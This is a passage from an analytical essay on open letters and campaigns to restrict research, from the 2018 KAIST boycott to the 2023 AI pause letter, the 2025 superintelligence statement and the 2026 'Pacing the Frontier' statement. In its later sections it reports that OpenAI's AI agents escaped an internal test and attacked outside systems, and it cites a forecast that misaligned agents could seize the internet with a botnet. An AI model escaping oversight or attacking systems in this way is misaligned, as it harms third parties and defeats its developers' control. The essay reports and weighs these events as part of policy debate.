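In 2018 Walsh tried a much narrower approach. KAIST, a leading South Korean university, had opened a research centre on AI and national defence with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Korean media reported that the centre's projects included armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines. Walsh and his colleagues asked KAIST's president for assurances but did not get them. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) describes the open letter that 56 AI and robotics researchers then wrote. Crowder (2018) reported that they would boycott all collaboration with KAIST until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Until then, they would not visit the university, host its staff or contribute to its research projects.

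The signers planned to release the letter on 4 April. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, quickly said in writing that the university had no intention of developing such weapons. The researchers had called off the boycott by 9 April.

On paper this was a complete success, but it is unclear how much it changed. Shin used almost exactly the signers' phrase, "meaningful human control", which is vague. According to NDTV, KAIST said the centre would work on command and control systems, navigation for large unmanned undersea vehicles, aircraft training and object recognition. The assurance did not clearly require KAIST to drop any of these. Walsh told Fortune (2018) that KAIST had broadly responded appropriately, though he still had "a few question marks". The Korea Times (2018) was more suspicious, and noted that KAIST had removed news of the centre's opening from its website.

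The signers got the assurance they asked for partly because KAIST could give it so easily. A university that doesn't want to build autonomous weapons loses nothing by saying so. A university might also make the promise while still wanting to build them, and foreign researchers would have trouble finding out. The assurance still gives KAIST's staff and journalists a public standard to hold the university to.

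### Predicting crime from faces

In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced a system that they said could predict from a photo of someone's face whether they were likely to be a criminal. Vice reported that the researchers claimed 80% accuracy and no racial bias. According to the university's press release, the academic publisher Springer was going to publish a paper on the system. On 23 June the Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of scholars and technologists who oppose the use of technology to expand policing and prisons, published an open letter to Springer. More than 1,000 people signed it, including academics at Harvard and MIT and staff at Google and Microsoft.

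The signers' scientific objection is to the labels used to train such a system, which is a stronger objection than that it would make too many mistakes. Researchers need photographs labelled "criminal" and "not criminal". Those labels come from police and courts, whose records show whom they caught and convicted, not everyone who broke the law. If police stop members of one group more often, more of that group will have records even if everyone offends at the same rate. A model can then score well by learning which faces the justice system tends to punish.

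Testing the system on more photographs won't reveal the problem if the new labels come from the same source, so a claim of 80% accuracy did not answer the letter's objection. According to Legal IT Insider, the signers also argued that the category of "criminality" is itself racially biased, a broader claim that a reader can reject while accepting the point about labels.

The signers wanted Springer to withdraw its offer to publish the paper, condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and acknowledge that it had encouraged such work. They also asked all publishers to refuse similar studies (Vulners). Springer Nature replied that it had never accepted the paper. The paper had been submitted for a volume of conference proceedings, and the series editor had decided to reject it on 16 June, a week before the letter appeared.

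If that account is right, the letter did not cause the rejection, although earlier criticism of the university's announcement may have contributed. The reply also addressed only the paper, not the broader demands. Those are much harder to check, since publishers would have to agree on which studies count as similar. For example, a study that uses arrest records to measure bias in policing uses the same data for the opposite purpose.

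### Machines that might suffer

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants to halt a line of research whose subject may not be possible at all. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a global moratorium until 2050 on "synthetic phenomenology", which means creating conscious experience in machines. It would ban research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

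1. All beings that can suffer matter morally for their own sake, and nothing else does. Metzinger calls this the principle of pathocentrism. If a machine could suffer, its suffering would count.
2. Scientists have no accepted theory of consciousness, so they cannot reliably tell which machines would be conscious. They could cause suffering without noticing, perhaps in forms that humans wouldn't recognise.
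3. People can copy software cheaply and in enormous numbers. One mistake could therefore lead to what Metzinger calls an "explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning a vast increase in the amount of suffering.
4. People have a duty to minimise the risk of such an explosion. As nobody can yet estimate that risk, researchers should not take it.

Metzinger wants the moratorium to become more precise as knowledge improves, so it could end before or after 2050. He suggests that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has states that feel bad to it, and cannot recognise its self-model as a model. If all four conditions are necessary, engineers could prevent suffering by making sure one is missing, and a later ban could cover far fewer systems.

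*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), the most direct reply to Metzinger, calls his argument unsound because it rests on a category error, roughly the mistake of ascribing human-like suffering to artefacts. If machines cannot suffer, a moratorium would protect nobody. But Metzinger's argument relies on uncertainty, so a critic has to show that machine suffering is impossible or extremely unlikely, not just that nobody has demonstrated it.

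Another possible reply to Metzinger is that engineers could build conscious machines that don't suffer. Pain is useful to animals because it makes them avoid damage, and a machine might avoid damage without feeling bad. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) explores this idea and raises doubts about it. If those doubts are justified, Metzinger's case becomes stronger, because developers would have a practical reason to build the feature that causes suffering.

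The first premise is also open to dispute. Mlsbt (2021), in *The problem of artificial suffering*, argues that the case for minimising the risk holds under most theories that judge actions by their consequences, not only those that give priority to suffering. That claim seems too broad, because most such theories also count happiness. They would weigh the possible suffering of machines against the possible happiness of others and whatever humans would lose by waiting.

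In practice, the moratorium would also restrict researchers who take machine consciousness seriously but not those who dismiss it, because a company that sincerely believes its models cannot be conscious doesn't "knowingly" risk making them so. No government has adopted the moratorium.

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, share much of Metzinger's concern but propose conditions instead of a stop. They think conscious AI may be possible soon, and that large numbers of such systems could suffer. They also worry about systems that merely seem conscious, which a moratorium on conscious machines would not necessarily prevent. They want organisations to:

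- give priority to research on understanding and assessing consciousness in AI, in order to prevent mistreatment;
- develop conscious systems only within constraints;
- proceed in phases;
- share what they learn, except where it would help irresponsible people to build such systems;
- avoid overconfident claims about what they understand or can create.

The Taipei Times (2025) reported that by February 2025 more than 100 people, including the actor and writer Stephen Fry, had signed an open letter backing the principles. According to Macao News, the research company Conscium organised both the letter and the paper. Lappas is affiliated with the company. Conscium's interest in the subject makes it relevant that the principles allow research on conscious machines to continue, though that interest doesn't make the principles wrong.

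The main argument for conditions rather than a ban is that scientists need research to find out which systems are conscious. Too broad a ban could prolong the ignorance that Metzinger gives as his reason for one. The main argument against conditions is that nobody can keep the risk of suffering low without a way to measure it, which the research is partly meant to develop. Enforcement is also weak. At a discussion of the principles held by PRISM, an organisation that has adopted them, one participant wanted more detail on who would be accountable when things go wrong (PRISM's *Confronting a Future with Conscious Machines*).

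### Why some requests worked

Three features help explain these results: whether the signers addressed a single decision-maker, whether outsiders could check what that decision-maker did, and whether the signers themselves could penalize it for refusing.

| Request | One addressee? | Checkable act? | Penalty the signers controlled? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No, but few laboratories | Yes | Disapproval from leading colleagues | Everyone complied |
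| Autonomous weapons, 2015–2018 | No, many states | Partly | None over states | No treaty by late 2026 |
| KAIST, 2018 | Yes | The promise, but not the research | Yes, a boycott | Written assurance within days |
| Springer, 2020 | Yes, for the main demand | Yes, for the paper | Mostly bad publicity | Paper rejected, by Springer's account before the letter |
| Moratorium on conscious AI, 2021 | No | Barely | None | Not adopted |
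| Consciousness principles, 2025 | No | Only in part | None | Voluntary adoption by some |

Requests with more of these features did better, but the six cases differ in too many other ways to prove that the features were responsible. How much the recipient had to give up by complying probably mattered at least as much. KAIST denied that it had ever planned to build the weapons, and Springer Nature denied that it had ever accepted the paper, so neither had to admit to giving up anything it wanted.

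Only the biologists clearly gave up work they wanted to do. They could do this because many of those who made the request ran the laboratories that would have to stop. Employees of AI companies who want limits on automated AI research are in a weaker position, because they do much of the work but their employers decide whether it continues.

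## Calls to pause or prohibit the most advanced AI development

Most people who have called for a halt to the most advanced AI development could not stop it themselves. Their two main texts, the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement, came from the Future of Life Institute.

### What the signers wanted in 2023

The signers of the 2023 pause letter wanted AI companies to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but the drafters never defined "powerful". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained about this in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute suggested measuring the computation used in a training run, which it said most researchers consider a good proxy for power. A pause could then apply to every run above some limit.

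The institute did not propose a numerical limit on computation, and outsiders couldn't derive one from GPT-4 because OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train the model. Better training methods also produce more capable models with the same computation, so a company might have stayed under the limit and still built a stronger model. Over six months, the gains from better methods would probably have been small.

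The signers addressed "all AI labs", but very few labs had the money and chips to train anything beyond GPT-4. The others could have continued their work, including companies trying to match GPT-4. The institute did not ask anyone to withdraw a product, so people could have kept using ChatGPT as before.

The signers wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but did not say who would verify it or how. They also asked for a system to track large pools of computing power, which is probably the most practical way to check that nobody is training a bigger model. No such system existed, and setting one up would almost certainly have taken longer than the pause.

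During the six-month pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols would have to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal trials. The Future of Life Institute's footnote cites the OECD's AI principles as a precedent, but they set a much weaker standard, that systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Ordinary cars arguably meet the OECD standard even though they kill people every day, but nobody could show that a car is safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

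The signers also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute conceded that all this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It mainly hoped that competing companies would use the time to coordinate, so the six months are best understood as time to start negotiating.

The drafters had some reason to think that companies might agree. OpenAI had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computation used to create new models. The signers answered, "That point is now." The institute believed that companies wanted to pause but felt pressure to keep up with each other, and that a joint promise would allow them all to pause. It had little evidence for this beyond the companies' public remarks about risk. Six months later Max Tegmark, who organised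 the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

The signers didn't say which governments should impose a moratorium if companies failed to agree, under what law or for how long.

### Objections to the pause

The drafters cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models, as evidence of AI's risks. Its authors, who include Mitchell, Bender and Timnit Gebru, disowned the letter. In a reply published by Gebru's research institute (DAIR, 2023), they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They argued that companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power, and that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from this. They said such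 talk also misplaces responsibility, because it suggests that software acts for itself when people at companies decide what to build. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted a say for the people AI already harms, such as workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering its outputs.

The Future of Life Institute replied that nobody has to choose between addressing present and future harms, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and US action against misleading claims about AI. This responds well to the charge that it didn't care about present harms, but does little to address the narrower complaint that the pause would not help artists whose work companies had already taken.

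LeCun and Andrew Ng, founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, held a public discussion in April 2023 to explain why they opposed the pause. Bill Gates and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt also opposed it, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023). Ng thought that models better than GPT-4 would do more good in fields such as education and health care, so delaying them would hurt people. He also thought that a pause was unworkable because competing companies and countries wouldn't slow down voluntarily, and that a law forcing them to would be even worse. He preferred more safety research, transparency and auditing, all of which the signers also wanted.

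LeCun was willing to regulate AI products but not research, because research is how people learn to make technology safer. This distinction is sensible in general but applies poorly to the proposed pause. In the same discussion, he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development, so by his own account the signers wanted to interrupt product development at OpenAI.

LeCun's other argument is better. He expected future AI to work quite differently from GPT-4, and compared writing safety rules for it to designing seat belts before anyone has built a car. If he was right, six months of work on protocols for GPT-4's successors would have taught people little about the systems that worried the signers most. But companies were about to build those successors, and someone worried specifically about them could still want the protocols.

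Ng was right that a voluntary pause would fail. His claim that nobody could implement a pause is less convincing for a single country, because few companies can train such models and their data centres are hard to hide. Ng also rejected the institute's precedent, the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. He said the biologists were working with viruses that might have infected people, whereas he saw no realistic way for an AI to escape. But the biological danger he found credible turned out to be negligible, so experts can misjudge which dangers are realistic.

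Others suspected that the pause would help OpenAI's competitors. Spinellis pointed out in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the limit matched OpenAI's best model exactly. Companies that were behind, including many that employed signers, could keep improving until they caught up. Musk, the most famous signer, had registered his own AI company earlier that month. A signer's self-interest is a reason to look closely at where the drafters set the limit, though it doesn't make a pause a bad idea.

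The institute answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. But if six months is too short for a rival to train something like GPT-4, it is probably also too short to learn how to make GPT-4's successors safe. The institute also argued that nobody "wins" by building a system they can't control, but this will persuade only people who already think the next system might be uncontrollable.

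A more technical objection is that computing power accumulates during a pause, which AI researchers call a "compute overhang". Chip makers keep making better chips, and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. When the pause ends, companies can make one large jump instead of several small steps, leaving people fewer chances to notice problems.

The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump in training computation could be when it ends. Suppose the computation a company can afford for its largest training run quadruples every year. It would double in six months and grow about a millionfold in ten years. Growth would slow during a pause, since companies buy many of their chips for training, and regulators could raise the limit in steps. The risk of a jump is therefore a weak objection to the 2023 pause letter but a more serious one to a prohibition that lasts for many years.

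Some people who wanted AI development to stop also declined to sign. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the signers were "asking for too little". He thought they were wrong to focus on AI that competes with humans, because the real danger begins once AI is smarter than humans.

### Why the organisers changed their request

The companies kept training larger models. A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, now the institute's executive director, complained in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that they had, if anything, sped up. He concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside" by lawmakers. This is probably why the organisers did not address companies in 2025.

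The organisers of the institute's 2025 superintelligence statement also thought they had less time, telling TIME at its launch that superintelligence might arrive in as little as one to two years. If it is that close and nobody knows how to control it, a six-month pause could easily end before anyone finds out how.

Other reasons seem likely, although the organisers did not give them. A limit based on one model goes out of date quickly, and by 2025 several companies had systems stronger than GPT-4. People who like the AI they already use would also find it easier to sign a call for a ban on superintelligence. According to Hardin, the signers were calling for controllable tools that solve specific problems in fields such as health and energy, not for slower AI development.

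Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter in 2023 because he thought it was deeply flawed, but he was glad it existed. He later decided he had been wrong to be glad, because opponents had spent years using the letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if they must all have wanted the pause it proposed.

| | 2023 pause letter | 2025 superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
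| For how long | At least six months | No fixed period |
| What would end it | The passage of time | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support |
| Who would have to act | AI companies, or governments if companies didn't | Nobody named, though a prohibition implies lawmakers |

The 2025 condition had a precedent in the 2023 letter, whose signers wrote that people should develop powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. But they did not make the end of the pause depend on this confidence. Companies could have resumed training after six months without agreeing on any protocols and still complied with the letter, although the signers asked for a pause of "at least" six months, which allowed for a longer one.

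### Who signed in 2025

The signatories came from a wide range of backgrounds. Hinton signed this time, as did the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the papal adviser on AI Paolo Benanti, two evangelical leaders, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bannon, Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Prince Harry also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also lists eight Nobel laureates, the singer Kate Bush, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

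An admiral's or a singer's opinion adds little to the evidence on whether engineers can control superintelligence, but it arguably counts as much as a programmer's on whether the world should build it, which is partly a political and moral question. The list is good evidence that people in more than one political camp oppose racing towards superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatures, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025), and had over 15,000 later that day. The count was 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote about it. The Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000, and the institute reported almost 65,000 in its next newsletter. The total later reached 134,015, according to the institute.

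The 2023 pause letter started with a similar number of signatures, more than 1,100 according to Fortune (2023), and passed 30,000 within six months. It then almost stopped growing, and had 31,810 in 2026. The 2025 superintelligence statement has more than four times as many. Most of its famous signatories were on it from the first day, so its later growth mainly shows that the campaign reached many members of the public, and is very weak evidence that AI researchers had become more worried.

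### Who would decide when to lift the prohibition?

The 2025 statement doesn't specify which scientists count towards a "broad scientific consensus", how many must agree or who would announce that they do.

In a debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark called for an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US agency that approves medicines. Companies would have to demonstrate that a system's risks were acceptably small, and independent experts with no financial interest would weigh its harms against its benefits. Tegmark said US law already requires something similar for nuclear reactors, whose builders must show by calculation that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

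Tegmark's opponent, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, replied that Tegmark's proposal was a licensing regime rather than a ban. Ball had a point, because the FDA can approve a medicine while many scientists still have doubts, and Tegmark's agency might likewise allow superintelligence before there was broad consensus. Russell said the statement is "not a ban" in the usual sense, but that description fits Tegmark's proposal better than the wording people signed.

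Ball also doubted that the comparison with other industries works. As he described it, aviation regulators require manufacturers to show specific facts about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, rather than prove that the plane won't crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent facts would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark could reply that this ignorance is the reason to wait, but it also means that his agency would start without an established test.

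Tegmark's favourite example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed over a hundred thousand American babies, which is badly wrong. The FDA had refused to approve it, and the great majority of the victims, probably somewhat more than 10,000, were born in other countries. The true history supports his argument better than his version does, because the FDA prevented most of the harm in the United States by demanding evidence first.

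"Strong public buy-in" is no easier to measure. It could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and the public could be American or global. The institute commissioned a US poll to accompany the statement, but neither the institute nor the signers said how much support would be enough. Companies could also try to manufacture support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signer and former OpenAI researcher, remembers colleagues there saying they needed to "sell the public on AGI" (AI that can do most things people can), or people would be angry and not let them build it.

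One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions. Probably very few have. But several heads of AI companies have signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, and the inventors of mobile phones gave no such warning about their product. If the risk is real, stricter conditions are reasonable for AI, though these two may still be too strict for anyone to meet.

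### Can anyone recognise superintelligence in advance?

A ban on superintelligence must specify what companies may not build, and Ball thinks any definition would cover too much. He described a system that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, greatly speeds up science and AI research, and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030, without the dangers that worry Tegmark, and thought a ban might well prohibit it.

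Ball's system might not meet the definition in the statement's preamble, which covers essentially all cognitive tasks. Jeffrey Ladish, who signed, stressed that these include persuasion and strategy as well as maths and code, and Ball's system could be hopeless at persuading people. But its developers may not know what it can do until they have trained it. A regulator would need a warning sign that it could check beforehand, such as the amount of computation, and that would raise the same difficulty as the 2023 pause letter.

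Mowshowitz suggests a looser test, which would forbid any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. The principle makes sense, but experts who disagree about how close superintelligence is would apply it very differently. Someone who thinks it is decades away would allow everything companies do now.

Tegmark doesn't think campaigners need to settle any of this first. He pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to restrict, which is true, since an inspector can see a child in a factory. The bloggers and researchers who defended the statement mostly took Tegmark's side. Scott Alexander, a blogger, argued that people can first establish that they share a goal and work out specific plans later.

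Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the promise to lift the ban once superintelligence could be built safely, because he couldn't see how safety research would proceed under a ban. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the organisers added the conditions as a compromise for people like Ball.

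### The case for a general halt and the case against it

Supporters of a halt usually start by pointing out that several companies say they want to build superintelligence. Tegmark argues that most scientists who work on the problem have no idea how to control something so much smarter than people. He compares it to a new species that is better than humans at everything, and sees no guarantee that humans would do well alongside it. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds are, so a company might cross one without noticing.

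In other industries, people can sue a company that harms them, and the fear of lawsuits makes companies careful. Tegmark asked Ball whom a company would pay "if we're all extinct". Ball conceded that liability fails in that case, and that very large, unlikely harms are a classic reason for governments to act beforehand. Supporters also think waiting would sacrifice little, because specialised tools could deliver most of what people want from AI. This seems to me the most optimistic part of their case, since a general system might find cures that narrower tools would miss, and people would die in the meantime.

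Ball doesn't dismiss the danger, but he thinks it is less likely than Tegmark does. He also thinks people could thrive in many possible futures alongside machines that are better than them at intellectual work. He sees no persuasive account of how extinction would happen, and suspects that no leading company would release a model that looked able to overthrow the US government. That last point assumes the company would recognise the danger in time, which Yudkowsky doubts.

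Ball's strongest argument is that a ban would create its own dangers. Researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculation alone, he argues, so someone has to build at least large parts of it and test them under tight control. If everyone else is under a ban, the approved group has a monopoly, perhaps run by a cartel of governments, on the most powerful technology in the world. He also doubts that countries would cooperate well enough to enforce a ban, and he expects a powerful regulator to drift from its purpose. Professions and companies that AI threatens would press it to block systems that eliminate jobs, and the public would lose useful technology that had nothing to do with extinction. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* is blunter and calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous.

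Supporters of a ban dispute that it has to concentrate power. One pointed out that governments already forbid technologies they consider unsafe without giving anyone a monopoly. Mowshowitz accuses Ball of offering only two choices, racing to superintelligence or an unchecked global authority, when there may be others. He agrees with Ball that nobody will ever prove superintelligence safe, but thinks the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other technologies.

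A critical question is therefore how much of the necessary safety research people can do on weaker systems. If they can do most of it, a prohibition would sacrifice relatively little knowledge and would not require a secretive group to build the dangerous system first. If the important problems appear only in systems close to superintelligence, Ball's worry about a monopoly is much more serious, but so is Yudkowsky's worry that the researchers wouldn't notice the danger in time.

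## Statements from people who work at AI companies

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for more freedom to speak publicly about AI risks in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If a dangerous capability appears during training, the company's employees will probably notice it first, and whether the public hears about it depends partly on what they are free to say.

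They argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems that outsiders don't, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees could tell the public, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them. Whistleblower laws were little help, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. The signers wanted companies to commit to four principles:

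- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have already earned, such as vested shares;
- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff voice concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

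The last principle is probably the hardest for a company to accept, since an employee might misjudge which secrets are relevant to safety. As a compromise, the signers proposed that staff try the anonymous channel first once a proper one existed.

Six of the 13 signers withheld their names. According to the letter, some feared retaliation because of how the industry had treated earlier critics. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signer still employed at either company. Readers can't judge the expertise of the anonymous signers, but this pattern supports their complaint that speaking openly was risky. None of the signers asked a company to slow down.

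### The 2026 pacing statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asked for a plan to slow the AI industry. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed it when it appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. About a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an internal test and attacked outside companies' systems.

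Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the incident alarmed many people in the industry. However, it probably did not prompt the statement. Anthropic had already published research in June pointing to the need for tools to pace AI development, and collecting so many names at rival companies probably took longer than a week.

The signers' argument has five steps:

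1. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. It is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but capabilities might advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems.
3. Companies, governments and society may therefore need the option to buy time for security measures and oversight.
4. Each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.
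5. Nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

They therefore asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not yet ask anyone to use them.

The first step describes what companies believe, so a reader can accept it and still suspect that the companies are wrong. The second and third steps concern a risk and an option, so someone who expects automated research to disappoint can still accept them, because a risk can be worth preparing for even when it is unlikely.

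The fourth step is the reason for involving governments. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute hoped that a joint promise would free companies from the same pressure, but each company also needs a way to check that the others have slowed. The signers wrote that the pressure is intense but did not call it irresistible, and OpenAI paused some training on its own that summer. But pausing for a few weeks to fix a known problem sets a company back much less than a year of slower progress.

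The signers didn't describe the tools they wanted. These would presumably include ways to measure how much AI research is automated and to verify what companies are doing in their data centres, as well as rules about who decides when to slow down. Nolan calls the language careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, who would have been more explicit about the risk of extinction, admired the wording because people could sign it without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether it is time to act.

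This request is far from a ban, and Dean Ball signed it even though he had argued against Tegmark's proposal to prohibit superintelligence. By July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing AI development would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so.

### What the signers' comments add

The leading signers included the people in charge of research at several competing companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed, as did Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signers from Google DeepMind included Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety, and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer.

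When the list had 1,171 names, 76 signers had added personal comments. People who comment probably feel more strongly than the rest, so the comments are a poor guide to the typical signer. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared automated AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted companies to coordinate to slow the race. Peter Wildeford of the advocacy group AI Policy Network had talked to many signers and told Fortune that "they don't want a pause", but the text is compatible with both positions.

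Some comments draw on the signers' own work. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating what AI systems can do, and the recent pace had still shocked him. That is fairly informative, because people who measure capabilities for a living should be harder to surprise than most. Dawn Song, who leads AI research at Meta, wrote that her tests show AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought that competition between countries would leave less and less room for error. (Misalignment means that a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended.)

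Other comments are forecasts. Zhao wrote that companies were "very close" to AI that can surpass the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. He knows Meta's unpublished work, but as the chief scientist of an AI company, he may also be too optimistic about what it can build.

### Amodei's case for slowing now

On 12 September, Amodei went beyond the statement he had signed and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly.

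His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the July incident. It did little damage, but he thought a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no probability, and nobody can check the forecast yet because its earliest date is March 2027.

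Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying the 2023 models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. His objection resembles LeCun's point about designing seat belts before anyone has built a car. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so Amodei thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

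People who signed the pause letter could reasonably reply that Amodei would have had less to ask for in 2026 if governments had begun setting up the auditing, regulators and tracking of computing power they requested in 2023.

He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

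1. Embedded evaluators. Each company gives an outside team, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's, so that it can examine training as well as finished models. Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others, and promised the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.
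2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast capabilities may grow without adequate checks. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors, so Amodei wanted governments to help.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

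The other two steps depend heavily on the first, since no company will trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can check it. By November, Mowshowitz thought the companies had fallen short of full employee-like access, partly because they wanted to protect their intellectual property. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he still called the original commitment excellent. Even when evaluators see everything they need, the public may not, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's findings showed.

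The third step is in tension with Amodei's aim of keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, which The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China would be slowing down alongside countries that were trying to keep it behind. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei could answer that American companies can risk slowing down only while they have a lead. That might persuade the US government, but the Chinese government would presumably want something in return.

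*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent fully automated AI research. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei has not made clear whether he would support a pause if every country joined it, which would remove the concern about authoritarian states. Mowshowitz also found no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible.

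### How rival executives replied

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the first essay. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that a day later he said companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes him as expecting progress to remain rapid, though slower than it would have been without monitoring and other safeguards.

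Musk wrote, "Dario is right." He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

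Of these four replies, Altman's was the only one with a new commitment that outsiders could later check.

### How firmly insiders predict an intelligence explosion

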